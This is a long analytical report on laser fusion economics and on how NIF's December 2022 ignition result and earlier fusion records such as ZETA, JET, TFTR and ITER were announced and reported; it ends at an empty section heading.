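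Woodruff, Durham and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard*, treat the laser as a set of repeated modules, whose cost could fall as factories make more of them. They also plan to attach standard error ranges to their estimates. For a project at the earliest stage of design, the usual range runs from as much as 50% below the estimate to 100% above it, and one project in five should still fall outside that range. Past projects, including NIF, justify a range that extends further above the estimate than below it. The United States cancelled a magnetic fusion machine, the National Compact Stellarator Experiment, after its costs rose far above early estimates that outside reviewers had approved.

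Developers are more optimistic. Pacific Fusion promises a machine at a tenth of NIF's capital cost, or about $350 million. However, Alexander and colleagues give that figure for a pulsed-power demonstration machine, so it is weak evidence for the price of a laser plant.

### Could fusion compete as a steady source?

The case for fusion is that it could supply power when wind and solar cannot. It would emit no carbon dioxide while running and could serve customers who need power at all hours, such as data centres. Its obvious rival is therefore new nuclear fission, which is expensive. In a December 2026 article on small fission reactors, the energy news site Joule Post puts the cost of their power at $130 to $190 per MWh, based on a project in Ontario, and cites the investment bank Lazard's range of $140 to $220 for large new reactors. A fusion plant that broke even at $100 per MWh would undercut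 both.

Woodruff and colleagues summarise industry reports that put the first commercial fusion plants at $150 to $200 per MWh, about the same as fission, and later ones at $60 to $100 once the industry has learned a lot from building them. They also describe MIT work on whole energy systems, which found that under strict climate policy fusion could supply a large share of the world's electricity and make decarbonisation much cheaper, provided that plants cost only a few thousand dollars per kilowatt and rarely broke down. At higher costs, fusion's best share fell sharply. Livermore's own design, LIFE, comes to $6 per watt, or $6,000 per kilowatt, so fusion's place in such a system would depend on plants becoming cheaper than that.

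The case against laser fusion starts with the price of new solar or wind power, which is roughly half of Joule Post's figures for small reactors. A fusion plant would also struggle to compete by running only when cheap renewables fall short, because most of its costs are the same whether it runs or not. If solar power took the daytime market and the example plant could sell only half its output, its break-even price would rise from about $100 to nearly $150. Batteries also let solar power compete after dark, so its comparison with fusion depends heavily on the cost of storage, which a price per MWh for solar alone leaves out.

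Fusion would have to get cheaper faster than its rivals do. In an independent study, *Nuclear energy*, published in *Nature Energy* in 2026, Tang, Noll and colleagues argue that magnetic and laser fusion are unlikely to become competitive because of their low expected experience rates. An experience rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time total installed capacity doubles. According to PulseAugur's *Fusion power cost declines may be slower than anticipated, study suggests*, the researchers estimate 2% to 8% for fusion, compared with the 8% to 20% that energy models often assume. They expect slow declines because fusion plants are large and complex. In IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost*, first author Lingxi Tang said that theirs was the first range for fusion backed by evidence.

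Suppose that electricity from the first 600-megawatt plant costs $150 per MWh and that the whole cost follows the experience rate. At a 20% rate, the cost would reach $60 after about four doublings, or 10 gigawatts of plants. At 8% it would take eleven doublings and about 1,200 gigawatts, around three times the capacity of all the world's fission reactors, and at 2% the cost would in practice never fall that far. But a fall to $100 would need only about 17 gigawatts at the 8% rate, so the study casts much more doubt on whether fusion can provide cheap power than on whether it can undercut fission.

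This argument is weakest in its experience rate, which the researchers had to infer from fusion's size and complexity because there are no plants to measure. A laser plant would contain hundreds of similar beamlines and many identical diodes, and factories often improve quickly at making such components. The chamber, the tritium plant and the turbine hall would benefit much less. Since these three may account for most of the cost, a low rate for the whole plant seems more likely than a high one.

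Cheap alternatives would also have a head start, because they would already have supply chains, trained workers and lenders who understand them. That advantage isn't permanent, since solar panels, turbines and reactors all wear out. Woodruff and colleagues note that if fusion arrived later, there could be more old plants to replace and more demand to meet. They add that the need for factories, permits and financing would still limit how fast fusion could spread, even if it were the cheapest option.

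In *Fusion is no longer science fiction, but affordable fusion might be* (The Straits Times, 2026), Tang concludes that governments should fund fusion as development research and not assume they will be able to buy it in 2040. That seems right for laser fusion. Breaking even at $100 per MWh already requires 25-cent targets, a wall that workers can replace in five weeks and loans at 2%, and an energy plan should not count on all three.

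## How was the December 2022 result announced, reported and criticised?

A target gain of 1.5 is so far from affordable electricity that the wording of the news mattered a great deal. Critics complained of two misreadings. One was that NIF had produced more energy than it used, and the other was that fusion power stations were now close. People could believe either without the other, and the two seem to have had different sources.

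### The leak and the announcement

After the shot on Monday 5 December, the team spent a week analysing its data and had outside experts review the results. The Financial Times broke the story on Sunday 11 December, before the laboratory had announced anything. According to The Week's *The latest nuclear fusion breakthrough explained*, three people who knew the preliminary results told the Financial Times that the laboratory had achieved a "net energy gain". An extract in Fuller Treacy Money's *Fusion energy breakthrough by US scientists boosts clean power hopes* includes the caution that many scientists thought fusion power stations were still decades away.

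Other outlets repeated the story on Monday. Common Dreams (2022) used the phrase "net energy gain" in its opening lines without explaining which energy it counted. The Guardian's *Breakthrough in nuclear fusion could mean ‘near-limitless energy’* (2022) specified 2.5 MJ of fusion energy from 2.1 MJ of laser energy, a gain of about 1.2. These leaked figures understated the result. For two days, the public had a claim of net energy from unnamed people, and reporters had no official account to check it against.

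The energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, announced the result in Washington on 13 December. Four others spoke: Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser; Jill Hruby, who headed the weapons agency; Marvin Adams, who ran its defence programmes; and Kim Budil, Livermore's director. The table compares what the speakers said, as transcribed in Rev's *U.S. Officials Announce Major Nuclear Fusion Breakthrough Transcript* (2022), with the Department of Energy's press release, *DOE National Laboratory Makes History by Achieving Fusion Ignition* (2022).

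| | Energy input named | Electricity from the grid | When fusion power might come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granholm | "the energy used to start the process" | – | The president's goal: within a decade |
| Prabhakar | Laser energy | – | No date |
| Hruby | None | – | No date |
| Adams | Laser energy | – | No date |
| Budil, prepared speech | None, but mentioned "target gain" | – | No date |
| Budil, answering reporters | Laser energy and electricity | 300 MJ | After "a few decades" of research |
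| Press release | Laser energy, but not in the subheading | – | No date from the department |

The electricity figure came out only when a reporter asked how much "wall plug energy" the shot had taken; no prepared speech included it. Budil answered that the laser needed about 300 MJ from the wall to deliver 2 MJ of light, and added that the achievement was a target gain greater than one. Mark Herrmann gave the same figure at the technical panel afterwards. The press release omits it, as does *NNSA Administrator Hruby’s remarks at the NIF press conference* (Hruby, 2022), the published text of her speech.

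Granholm's wording was loose, and so was the press release's subheading, which described more fusion energy "than was used to drive it". Fusion researchers call the laser a driver, so to them the phrase suggests the laser pulse, but other readers could easily take it to include the electricity that powered the laser. The release's first paragraph accurately compares the fusion energy with the laser energy.

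The House Science Committee Democrats' *Committee Members Congratulate NIF on Breakthrough Achievement of Fusion Ignition* (2022) added to the confusion. It defines ignition as the moment when fusion heating exceeds cooling, then explains this as getting at least as much energy "out" as "in". Omar Hurricane complained that people conflate these two definitions.

### A decade or a few decades?

Granholm called the result a huge step towards President Biden's goal of commercial fusion within a decade, but said much remained to be done. The White House had set that goal in March 2022 for every kind of fusion, and it was already ambitious. According to a Nuclear Newswire report carried by Publicnow (2022), the plan drew on a National Academies study that aimed for a 50-megawatt pilot plant between 2035 and 2040.

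Budil gave a very different timescale when a Bloomberg reporter asked about commercial use. She said "probably decades", though not five or six, and thought that a few decades of well-funded research could put engineers in a position to build a power plant. She was estimating when construction might start, and the plant would produce electricity only later.

Another reporter asked how a ten-year goal was consistent with an estimate of several decades. Budil replied that magnetic fusion technology was further along, whereas laser fusion had first needed a capsule that ignites. She also warned against imagining NIF plugged into the grid. Her answer is reasonable, but it implies that the ten-year goal depended mainly on magnetic fusion, not the laser fusion the officials were celebrating. Granholm had blurred this distinction a few minutes earlier, when she mentioned the ten-year goal and said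 the shot "shows that it can be done".

Thomas judged that all the speakers were careful not to imply a simple path from ignition to practical energy. That is fair to Budil and to Hruby, who spoke of "first tentative steps" towards clean energy, but generous to Granholm. In its press release, the department wrote that affordable laser fusion still needed many advances in science and technology, but it also quoted Senator Charles Schumer, then the majority leader, as saying that the result put the country "on the precipice" of a future without fossil fuels. It quoted another senator, Jack Reed, as saying there was still a long way to go.

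### Headlines and opening lines

The sample consists of headlines and early passages from fifteen news items, most of them in English. It is not random, and an article that is imprecise at the start may be clearer further down. Four of the items come from *Cool it!* (notaram, 2022), a repost of an Economist article that quoted them as examples of overexcitement, so they make the sample look worse than the coverage as a whole.

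Only three of the fifteen articles, from the Guardian, Science News and Nuclear Newswire, named the energy input. The headline of Science News' *In a breakthrough experiment, nuclear fusion finally makes more energy* said that fusion finally made more energy "than it uses", but a caption just below compared the output with what "the lasers put in". Nuclear Newswire first wrongly compared the output with the energy "delivered to the capsule", although the capsule had absorbed only about an eighth of the laser energy. Its next sentence correctly gave 2.05 MJ as the input to the target.

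The others did not specify which energy input they meant. Tsui (2022), in *U.S. scientists make nuclear fusion breakthrough in quest for limitless, clean energy*, wrote on the news site Semafor that the reaction had produced more energy "than it took to create". Greshko (2022), in *Scientists achieve a breakthrough in nuclear fusion. Here’s what it means*, wrote for National Geographic that it had produced more energy "than went into it". Specialist publications used the same shorthand. Schirber (2022), in *Gaining Ground in Nuclear Fusion*, written for the American Physical Society, reported a reaction that "produced more energy than it consumed", and Physics Today announced "an energy gain" in its subheading.

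None of the fifteen reports mentioned electricity from the grid in its headline or early lines. Only the Financial Times and Nuclear Newswire gave a timescale for fusion power, and both said decades, though Nuclear Newswire also mentioned the official target of a pilot plant in the late 2030s. Greshko's subheading included the warning "a long way to go" but no date. Fortune's report, *US scientists just announced a major nuclear fusion breakthrough* (Bove, 2022), led with Granholm's praise for the achievement.

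Five of the fifteen referred to limitless, near-limitless, unlimited or infinite energy. The Wall Street Journal wrote in its headline that the breakthrough was speeding up the "quest to unlock limitless energy source", and the Swedish daily Svenska Dagbladet wrote that "we" were a step closer to unlimited energy. These words describe how plentiful fusion fuel might be, which the shot did not test. They also don't predict when fusion will supply electricity, so a reader could finish the headline with a strong sense of progress but no idea whether to expect it in 2030 or 2080.

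Some reporters gave the missing facts. The Post Millennial, a conservative site that was mocking the Biden administration's plans, quoted the NPR reporter Geoff Brumfiel as saying that the lasers used 300 MJ per shot and that electricity was decades away. Smithsonian Magazine reported Budil's estimate and a less hopeful one from Tony Roulstone, a nuclear engineer at Cambridge. He thought fusion would not be a major source of power before the 2060s or 2070s without a larger breakthrough. Nuclear Newswire described the headlines before the announcement as a mixture of awe and scepticism.

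### Did public opinion change?

There has been little systematic research on how people understand fusion. *Professional Perspectives on Community and Public Engagement with Fusion Energy* (Owens, Daly and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 review of social science research on fusion that included only 14 publications. Researchers working on media and social media have mostly studied other questions. *Dataset of the Doctoral Dissertation “The Energy to Come”* (Giacometti, 2024) covers 15 fusion films, series and documentaries from 1976 to 2024. AGCI's *August 2024 Research Review* (2024) describes a University of Michigan study of 1.26 million Twitter posts, but these were about nuclear power in general.

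Britain has the best survey for a before-and-after comparison. The energy ministry, DESNZ (2023), asks a random sample of more than 4,000 people the same questions every few months. The share who had heard of fusion energy rose from 64% in autumn 2022 to 67% in spring 2023. This is weak evidence that the December news had an effect, because awareness of carbon capture, which had no comparable breakthrough, rose from 63% to 67% over the same months. Awareness of fusion had also been rising slowly before the announcement, from 62% in autumn 2021, according to DESNZ (2024). It then levelled off, and DESNZ (2025) put it at 66%.

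Support for developing fusion hardly changed between the two surveys and stood at 51% in spring 2023. So the announcement had at most a small effect on British awareness, and no visible effect on support. The ministry asked a more relevant question in autumn 2022, when 52% of those who had heard of fusion agreed that it would make an important contribution to a greener energy supply, but the spring 2023 results include no comparable figure.

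In *Americans' Views of Fusion Energy* (2024), Jenkins-Smith, Silva and colleagues surveyed 2,016 US adults between 19 and 30 January 2023, about six weeks after the announcement. Around 56% supported building fusion plants, 14% opposed them and the rest were unsure. According to the University of Oklahoma's *Americans Supportive but Misinformed About Fusion Energy's Promise* (2024), fewer than half had heard of fusion energy, and many confused it with fission. If that is right, about half the country either missed the news coverage or did not remember it.

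Jenkins-Smith and colleagues also asked people when fusion would be ready for widespread use, but first told them it was "not yet ready for widespread use". The answers are therefore a poor guide to what the headlines had led people to expect. The researchers also had no earlier American survey for comparison.

YouGov's *Energy Sources* (2022), a poll from 14 to 16 December, asked whether fusion energy would be commercially available within 50 years, which doesn't distinguish people who expected a power station in 2030 from those who expected one in 2070. In a YouGov poll on 17 energy sources, 45% of Americans viewed fusion positively, 20% negatively and 35% had no opinion. CivicScience found that about half of US adults said the breakthrough made them more optimistic about fighting climate change, and a fifth said much more optimistic. But asking people whether good news has made them more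 optimistic encourages them to say yes, and some may have first heard the news from the question.

None of these surveys can show how many people came to believe that NIF produced more energy than it used, or that fusion power was near. Claims that the coverage misled "the public" therefore rest on its wording and on anecdotes.

### Did the money follow?

Most of the funding officials mentioned that week came from earlier decisions. Granholm cited a $50 million programme for fusion pilot-plant designs, which the department had announced in September. She also said private investment had reached nearly $3 billion in the previous year, so the investment boom was well under way before the shot.

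Schumer announced a record authorisation of more than $624 million for inertial fusion in the annual defence bill. He presented it as building on the breakthrough, but he spoke eight days after the laser shot, which left very little time for the result to influence the bill. The money was also for the weapons agency's programme. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate law.

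Members of Congress used the result to press for civilian fusion spending that they had already authorised but not fully funded. The Energy Act of 2020 had set an initial target of $25 million a year for inertial fusion energy, but the department was requesting only $3 million. According to Thomas, the CHIPS and Science Act set a target of about $1 billion a year for the department's whole civilian fusion programme, roughly $300 million above its budget at the time. Representative Zoe Lofgren, whose district neighboured the laboratory, called for full funding and "likely more". The result clearly gave supporters a better argument, but it is harder to say whether it brought in more money, because private investment and political support were already growing.

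### What the critics said

Steven Krivit, a science writer who runs the website New Energy Times, made the best-known complaint. He had spent years criticising similar claims about ITER, the international tokamak. In WHYY's *Why the nuclear fusion ‘net energy gain’ is more hype than breakthrough* (2022), he said officials had "completely omitted the power to operate" the device, which he put at about 400 MJ. He called the result irrelevant in practice and accused scientists promoting it of playing word games.

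Krivit was right about the press release and the prepared speeches. He was wrong if he meant the whole event, since Budil gave the figure in front of the cameras. His 400 MJ is probably too high, though this hardly affects his point. The word "irrelevant" is too strong, because no laser power plant could work without a capsule that ignites.

The physicist Matt Strassler welcomed the news on the day but regretted it two days later. In *Fusion Confusion*, Strassler (2022) wrote that the officials "neglected to mention" the 300 MJ of electricity and that he had been too trusting. He still thought the scientists had made tremendous progress, with about ten times the energy of 2019. But he miscalculated the energy balance, subtracting both the 300 MJ of electricity and the 2 MJ of laser light from the 3 MJ of fusion energy to get a loss of 299 MJ. The laser light comes out of the 300 MJ, so the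 loss was about 297 MJ. WHYY wrongly described the 2.05 MJ of laser light as energy injected "directly into the fuel", which received less than a hundredth of that.

Freethink's *Here’s what that fusion power breakthrough really means* (2022) disputed the word "breakthrough", arguing that a rise in output from 70% to 154% of the laser energy was only incremental. This has some merit, since the jump in August 2021 was larger. But the December shot showed that the team could repeat that result and improve on it.

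The Economist objected on different grounds. It stressed that NIF exists to study the physics of hydrogen bombs, and found it "inconceivable" that commercial fusion's future lay with lasers. The inefficiency of lasers is a good reason for doubt, but "inconceivable" is too strong. The point about weapons is sound, though officials had not hidden the facility's purpose. Granholm listed national security before clean energy, the release's subheading mentioned nuclear weapons, and Adams said the national security benefits would come "more immediately". None of the fifteen headlines, however, mentioned weapons.

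In the opinion article *El elixir de la energía eterna*, Quesada Molina (2023), a nuclear physicist in Seville, complained that excitement about one laser experiment had spread to all of fusion research, bringing announcements of an imminent cure for the energy crisis. He thought fusion would not provide practical electricity for a long time, "if ever".

### Where did the misreadings start?

The idea that NIF had made more energy than it used started with the people describing the result. The Financial Times's sources were already talking about a "net energy gain" on the Sunday, so the officials' wording on Tuesday cannot have caused the first headlines. But by then the department had seen two days of such coverage, and it could have put the 300 MJ figure in the press release, since Budil plainly knew it. Instead, the release's subheading and Granholm's speech used phrases that were easy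 to misread, and headline writers copied or shortened them. Even a professional physicist who follows such news closely came away with the wrong impression, so it would be unfair to blame careless readers.

The idea that fusion power was close came more from the headlines than from officials. Defenders of the announcement are right that officials said decades of work remained, and Budil said so clearly in answer to the first question from the press. But this does not answer Krivit, because people could know that a power plant was decades away without knowing how much electricity the experiment used. Officials were also partly to blame for the confusion about dates. Granholm tied a laser experiment to a ten-year goal that depended mostly on magnetic fusion, and the department included Schumer's "precipice" remark in its press release.

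## How have other fusion records been reported, and what followed them?

The December 2022 result was real, but many reports left out the energy input and some made fusion power sound close. The table compares that result with eleven earlier and later announcements to show whether such reporting is usual. ZETA was a British machine of the 1950s that held hot gas in a ring, TFTR was a tokamak at Princeton, New Jersey, and Fuse and General Fusion are private companies.

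| Announcement | Measurement | Boundary or yardstick | Next step actually reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZETA, January 1958 | About a million neutrons per pulse | None, because nobody knew what had produced the neutrons | Withdrawal in May 1958 |
| JET, November 1991 | 1.7 MW of fusion power | 15 MW of injected heating | 16 MW in 1997 |
| TFTR, 1993–94 | 10.7 MW of fusion power | 39.5 MW of injected heating | Closure in 1997, short of breakeven |
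| JET, autumn 1997 | 16 MW of fusion power | 24 MW of heating | No tokamak has broken even |
| NIF, autumn 2013 | 14 kilojoules | Energy absorbed by the fuel | Scientific breakeven in December 2022 |
| NIF, August 2021 | 1.3 MJ | NIF's earlier yields | Scientific breakeven in December 2022 |
| JET, 2022 | 59 MJ in five seconds | JET's 1997 energy record | 69 MJ in 2023 |
| NIF, December 2022 | 3.15 MJ | Laser light on the target | Target gain of 4.1 in April 2025 |
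| JET, 2024 | 69 MJ in six seconds | JET's earlier energy records | None, as JET had closed |
| ITER's tenfold claim | 500 MW (a design target) | 50 MW of heating into the plasma | Still under construction |
| Fuse, August 2026 | 1.27 trillion neutrons in one shot | Other fusion companies | None yet |
| General Fusion, October 2026 | Electron temperature of 1.1 keV | Other machines that compress plasma slowly | None yet |

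Only ZETA's result was false. The other figures are sound as far as anyone knows, but people described some of them wrongly and read too much into others.

### ZETA, the false result

The ZETA machine at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, drove a current of up to 200,000 amps through deuterium gas. The current's magnetic field squeezed and heated the gas. In August 1957 the machine began to produce about a million neutrons per pulse. Light from impurities in the gas suggested a temperature of up to 5 million degrees, at which fusion should have made roughly that many neutrons. The match gave the team reasonable grounds to think it had seen fusion in a hot gas.

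The neutrons could also have come from a process in which strong electric fields accelerate a few nuclei, which fuse when they hit slower ones even if most of the gas is cool. A power plant can't use this process, because it always takes more energy than it returns. Harwell's director, the Nobel laureate John Cockcroft, told 400 reporters on 24 January 1958 that nobody had proved which process had produced the neutrons. According to ITER's *Sixty years ago* (2018), the reporters kept pressing him until he said he was "90 percent certain" that they came from fusion. He also called the work a greater achievement than Sputnik.

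The Daily Sketch announced "A Sun of our own!" Pease (2008) recalled for the BBC, in *The story of 'Britain's Sputnik'*, that most papers expected fusion electricity in 20 years. Experts and politicians were no more careful. Austin quotes an editorial in Nature that hailed "the successful control of the thermonuclear reaction", and Hansard (1958), the record of Parliament, records a member asking four days later for a simple explanation of the "successful experiment". Life magazine, by contrast, warned that control of fusion energy might be a lifetime away, according to ITER's *The "doughnut method" and the Perhapstron*.

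The American physicist Lyman Spitzer doubted the result from the start because ZETA did not seem able to heat its gas so quickly. In February and March the Harwell physicist Basil Rose measured the neutrons' directions. Neutrons from a uniformly hot gas should have no preferred direction, but these had one, and it flipped when he reversed the current. In May the laboratory announced that at least 95% of the neutrons had not come from hot fuel. Time magazine reported that they apparently came from fast atoms hitting slow ones.

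Alan Gibson, who had worked on ZETA, told the BBC that Cockcroft's 90% was an honest estimate which journalists "took as gospel". His colleague R. S. Pease was more critical of the leadership, writing in a foreword to Hendry and Lawson's *Fusion Research in the UK 1945-1960* (1993) that excitement had overridden their judgement. Pease seems closer to the truth, because Harwell could have made Rose's measurements before it invited the press. They took only weeks, and his detector stood in the same hangar as ZETA.

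In February 1959, Britain cancelled ZETA's planned successor, which was supposed to produce net power. ZETA ran until 1968 and was a productive research machine.

### The tritium records of the 1990s

For decades most tokamaks ran on deuterium alone, which is easier to handle but releases far less energy. JET first added a substantial amount of tritium in November 1991. The Los Angeles Times' *Lab Reports Nuclear Fusion ‘Milestone’* (1991) reported about 1.7 MW of fusion power, sustained for two seconds, from 15 MW of injected heating. That is a gain of about 0.11. The article says that JET had not released as much energy as it took in, and that commercial plants were decades away. Researchers hoped to break even "perhaps within the decade".

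JET's scientists were less clear in their own paper, *Perspective on Nuclear Fusion* (1992), which says that "breakeven has been achieved" in deuterium. No JET shot had released as much energy as its heaters supplied. The claim almost certainly rests on a calculation of what the same plasma would have released if half the fuel had been tritium. Specialists knew this convention, but other readers would have taken the sentence literally.

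TFTR was the first tokamak to use equal parts deuterium and tritium. Its first shot with this fuel, in December 1993, produced 3 MW, or 12% of the heating power. Physics Today's *Princeton Tokamak Begins Experiments with Tritium-Deuterium Plasmas* (1994) gave that percentage and added that the machine would probably not reach breakeven. Newspaper coverage was more hopeful. The New York Times wrote that the experiments might eventually lead to "an inexhaustible source of energy", as quoted in Fifth Estate's *Fusion Power* (1995). In The Christian Science Monitor's *What the Fusion-Power Breakthrough Means*, the laboratory's deputy director, Dale Meade, said that fusion had reached "scientific feasibility", meaning that researchers knew enough to build a reactor that would ignite.

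In November 1994 TFTR reached 10.7 MW of fusion power, slightly above its original target of 10 MW. The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists Announce Fusion Breakthrough At Princeton U. Lab* said commercial fusion was decades away and gave the 39.5 MW of injected power only near the end. The Los Angeles Times had also given the input late in its article. Judged only by their headlines and opening lines, as the December 2022 coverage was in the previous section, both articles would count as omitting the input, even though they included it.

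TFTR closed in April 1997 despite its record. Associated Press' *Officials Pull Plug on Key Fusion Reactor* (1997) attributed the closure to budget cuts and reported that the laboratory's funding was set to fall to $52 million, from $111 million in 1992. The story compared the record 10.7 MW with the needs of 10,000 homes but didn't mention that heating the plasma had used nearly four times as much power. The Princeton laboratory's summary, *TFTR achievements*, treats the record as less important than the discovery that plasmas with tritium hold their heat about 20% longer.

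JET overtook TFTR in September 1997. *JET Sets New Records* (Fusion Program Notes, 1997) listed simultaneous records for fusion power, fusion energy and the ratio of fusion energy to heating. Physics World reported a fusion power of 12.9 MW, 60% of the input. According to ITER, JET reached 16 MW of fusion power from 24 MW of heating later that year, a gain of 0.67.

That was still short of the breakeven that JET's researchers had hoped for in 1991, and no tokamak has reached it since. The private tokamak SPARC may be the next to try. Its builders hope to produce its first plasma in 2027, two years later than planned.

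Which tokamak did best depends on the measure. Wurzel and Hsu note that JET holds the record for gain, while TFTR holds the record for the "triple product" of density, temperature and confinement time, because its fuel was exceptionally hot.

### Net energy in 2013

On 28 September 2013 a NIF shot released 14 kilojoules, slightly more energy than its fuel had absorbed. The BBC reported this correctly nine days later. Physics Today's *Confusion plagues fusion news from the National Ignition Facility in California* (2013) documented how other outlets then left out the words "absorbed by the fuel". Engineering.com ran the headline "Fusion reaction produces net energy", and Petroleum News wrote that the reaction had generated more energy than it took to cause it. Fox News got the comparison wrong at first but gave it correctly later in its article. NBC, the Telegraph and Ars Technica got it right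 from the start.

The laser had delivered 1.8 MJ, so the target gain was 0.0077. The correction in Physics Today also contained a small error, at one point describing the input as the energy absorbed by the "fuel capsule". The capsule absorbs far more energy than the fuel inside it, and NIF's fusion yield did not exceed the capsule's absorbed energy until August 2021.

A federal government shutdown had closed the laboratory's press office, so reporters had nobody to ask. In December 2022, the leaked story similarly ran for two days without an official account. A claim that holds only within a narrow boundary seems especially likely to be repeated without that limit when reporters copy from each other.

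People inside the project also misjudged how far NIF was from ignition. After an 8-kilojoule shot in August 2013, Ed Moses, who ran NIF, said it was "a factor of four to five away from ignition". If he meant yield, NIF should have ignited at about 40 kilojoules, but it reached 170 kilojoules in early 2021 without igniting. The December 2022 shot, the first to break even at the target, released about 225 times as much energy as the September 2013 shot.

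### ITER's tenfold claim

ITER is designed to release 500 MW of fusion power while its heaters put 50 MW into the plasma. In 2013 the ITER organisation described its goal as "to deliver ten times the power it consumes". That was wrong, because the heaters draw more power than they put into the plasma, and the site's pumps, refrigerators and magnets also use power.

Steven Krivit, who later objected to the NIF announcement, collected claims about ITER's energy output on his website, New Energy Times. Its *News Publications (Chronological)* quotes a 2005 statement in Nature that ITER would be the first fusion experiment to generate "more energy than it uses". Its *Public Communications by Fusion Representatives* quotes much the same words from a US State Department journal a year later.

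A better estimate comes from a Japanese fusion group's web page, which Krivit (2018) reproduced. The group expected the ITER site to draw about 200 MW of electricity during a pulse. Reactions in the surrounding materials would raise the heat to about 600 MW, and a steam plant could turn a third of that into electricity. That would give 200 MW out for 200 MW in, or no net electricity. In *ITER's net loss*, a letter to Physics Today, Krivit estimated a loss of at least 80 MW. The two estimates count different things, but neither is close to a tenfold gain.

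ITER argues that the machine is an experiment, so the energy balance that matters is the one in the plasma. It also says that turbines would not have been worth their cost, since the machine will run too rarely to generate much electricity. Both points are fair and justify the choice of measure, but they don't justify the word "consumes".

Krivit's complaints had some effect. Krivit (2019) reported in a letter to the European commissioner Miguel Arias Cañete that the European Parliament's research service and FuseNet, an education network, had partly or fully corrected similar statements. ITER now promises a tenfold return "in its plasma" on its website. But EUROfusion, the consortium of European fusion laboratories, has a web page that describes future plants with a gain of 30 as "producing 30 times the power they consume", or ten times after conversion to electricity. If the heaters were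 about 40% efficient, as the Japanese group assumed for ITER, the ten would drop to four, before counting the power used by the pumps and refrigerators.

JET's ratio shrinks in the same way. In WHYY's *A fusion experiment promised to be the next step*, Krivit recalled asking JET's scientists how much electricity it could have returned if connected to the grid. The answer was about 1% of what it used, not the 67% he had assumed.

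### Energy records without a record gain

NIF's August 2021 shot set a record for fusion yield. Nuclear News' *National Ignition Facility experiment achieves record-breaking yield* (2021) opened with the yield of more than 1.3 MJ, eight times that spring's yield and 25 times the 2018 record. Those comparisons were accurate and, unlike "net energy", hard to misunderstand. But the opening left out the 1.9 MJ of laser energy, so readers could not tell from it that the shot had fallen short of breakeven. Attempts to repeat the shot failed, which made the excitement look premature for a year, but NIF then broke even, so enthusiasm in 2021 would have been more accurate than dismissal.

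JET set its last two records at a lower gain than it had reached in 1997. In February 2022 the UK Atomic Energy Authority announced, under the headline *Fusion energy record demonstrates powerplant future* (Woodley, 2022), that JET had released 59 MJ over five seconds, more than double its 1997 energy record. EUROfusion's *European researchers achieve fusion energy record* states that JET had not beaten its 1997 peak power, but gives neither the heating energy nor the gain. Fusion Program Notes' *JET tokamak achieves record fusion energy release* (2022) gives the gain as 0.33, compared with 0.7 in 1997.

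The press mostly followed the official version. Onians (2022), in *Scientists in Britain smash fusion energy record*, reported for the news agency AFP that scientists hailed a milestone towards cheap, clean power. A Financial Times story, which Dagens Næringsliv ran in Norway as *European scientists in ‘landmark’ nuclear fusion breakthrough*, compared the energy released to the amount needed to boil about 60 kettles. The gain was 0.33, so the energy used to heat the plasma would have boiled about 180 kettles.

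JET's record makes it more likely that a machine with superconducting magnets could run for much longer, because five seconds is more than ten times as long as heat stayed in JET's plasma. According to Wurzel and Hsu, JET's researchers wanted long pulses and practice for ITER, and had not designed the experiments to raise the gain. A power plant needs steady operation as well as gain, but a record for energy did not mean JET was closer to breakeven than before.

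EUROfusion's *Breaking New Ground* encouraged that mistake in 2024 by describing JET's final record of 69 MJ as 20 times the energy of a NIF shot from October 2023. JET had needed nearly 190 MJ of heating, for a gain of 0.37, whereas the NIF shot had released 3.4 MJ from 2.2 MJ of laser light, a gain of about 1.5. The release also understated NIF's result by saying that the shot had produced more energy than the fuel pellet absorbed. NIF had achieved that ten years earlier, and the 2023 shot had also exceeded the energy of the laser light.

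JET closed in December 2023, so nobody could build on the record there. ITER is due to start research operations in 2034 and to start using deuterium and tritium in 2039.

### Records announced by companies in 2026

On 8 October 2026 the Canadian company General Fusion announced as a "world first" that its LM26 machine had heated plasma to 1.1 keV, or about 13 million degrees. MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026) explains that the "first" applies only to machines that compress plasma slowly. Large tokamaks routinely run ten times hotter, which is about the temperature a reactor would need. The UK Atomic Energy Authority took part in the measurement but had also built a key part of the instrument, so the check was not fully independent.

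The result looks like solid progress for General Fusion. Wurzel and Hsu describe earlier tests in which the company crushed plasma with explosives. In the best one, the density rose almost 200-fold, but the electrons stayed at about 0.2 keV because they lost heat faster than the compression could add it. Getting past 1 keV suggests that the company has reduced this heat loss. Its next target is the tenfold rise in temperature. It has given no date for that, but it plans a first power plant around 2035.

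Fuse, a Californian company, claimed a narrower record in August. Proctor (2026), in *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company*, reported 1.27 trillion neutrons from a single shot, the most by any commercial fusion company. NIF's December 2022 shot made almost 900,000 times as many. Even if every neutron came from deuterium and tritium, Fuse's shot released less than 4 joules of fusion energy. As ZETA's physicists found, a neutron count alone can't show that the fuel was hot.

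Both companies' descriptions of their results are accurate if the qualifying words are kept. Companies have an incentive to look for a category in which they come first, and there will be more such categories as more companies enter the field.

### Does December 2022 fit a pattern?

The December 2022 result most resembles the 2013 shot and the ITER claim. In each case the figure was sound, but people treated a comparison with one energy input as a comparison with all the energy used. This happened with both lasers and tokamaks over at least 17 years, so the wording of one press release can't fully explain it. Predictions of imminent fusion power were less consistent. They dominated the British headlines of 1958, but the American newspaper reports of the 1990s repeatedly said that power plants were decades away.

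NIF's target gain nearly tripled in the 28 months after December 2022, which is more progress than usually follows a fusion record. Experiments have taken much longer to reach more demanding thresholds. NIF took nine years to go from breakeven in the fuel to breakeven at the target, and tokamaks have still not reached breakeven 29 years after JET's best attempt.

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often fusion announcements disappoint, because several are famous for having disappointed. For example, Deseret News compiled *Fusion claims have been made before* in 1989, when two chemists in Utah claimed to have achieved fusion in a jar, and it chose earlier claims that had failed.

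A list of successes would look different. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported that their T-3 tokamak had reached 10 million degrees, but many Western researchers suspected a mistake like the one at ZETA. After a British team took a laser thermometer developed on ZETA to Moscow and confirmed the result, laboratories around the world began building tokamaks. TFTR, which appears here as a machine that closed without breaking even, also met its power target. Calculating a fair failure rate would require listing every announcement from a given period before anyone knew the outcomes.

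## How much should such a milestone change a forecast of fusion power?

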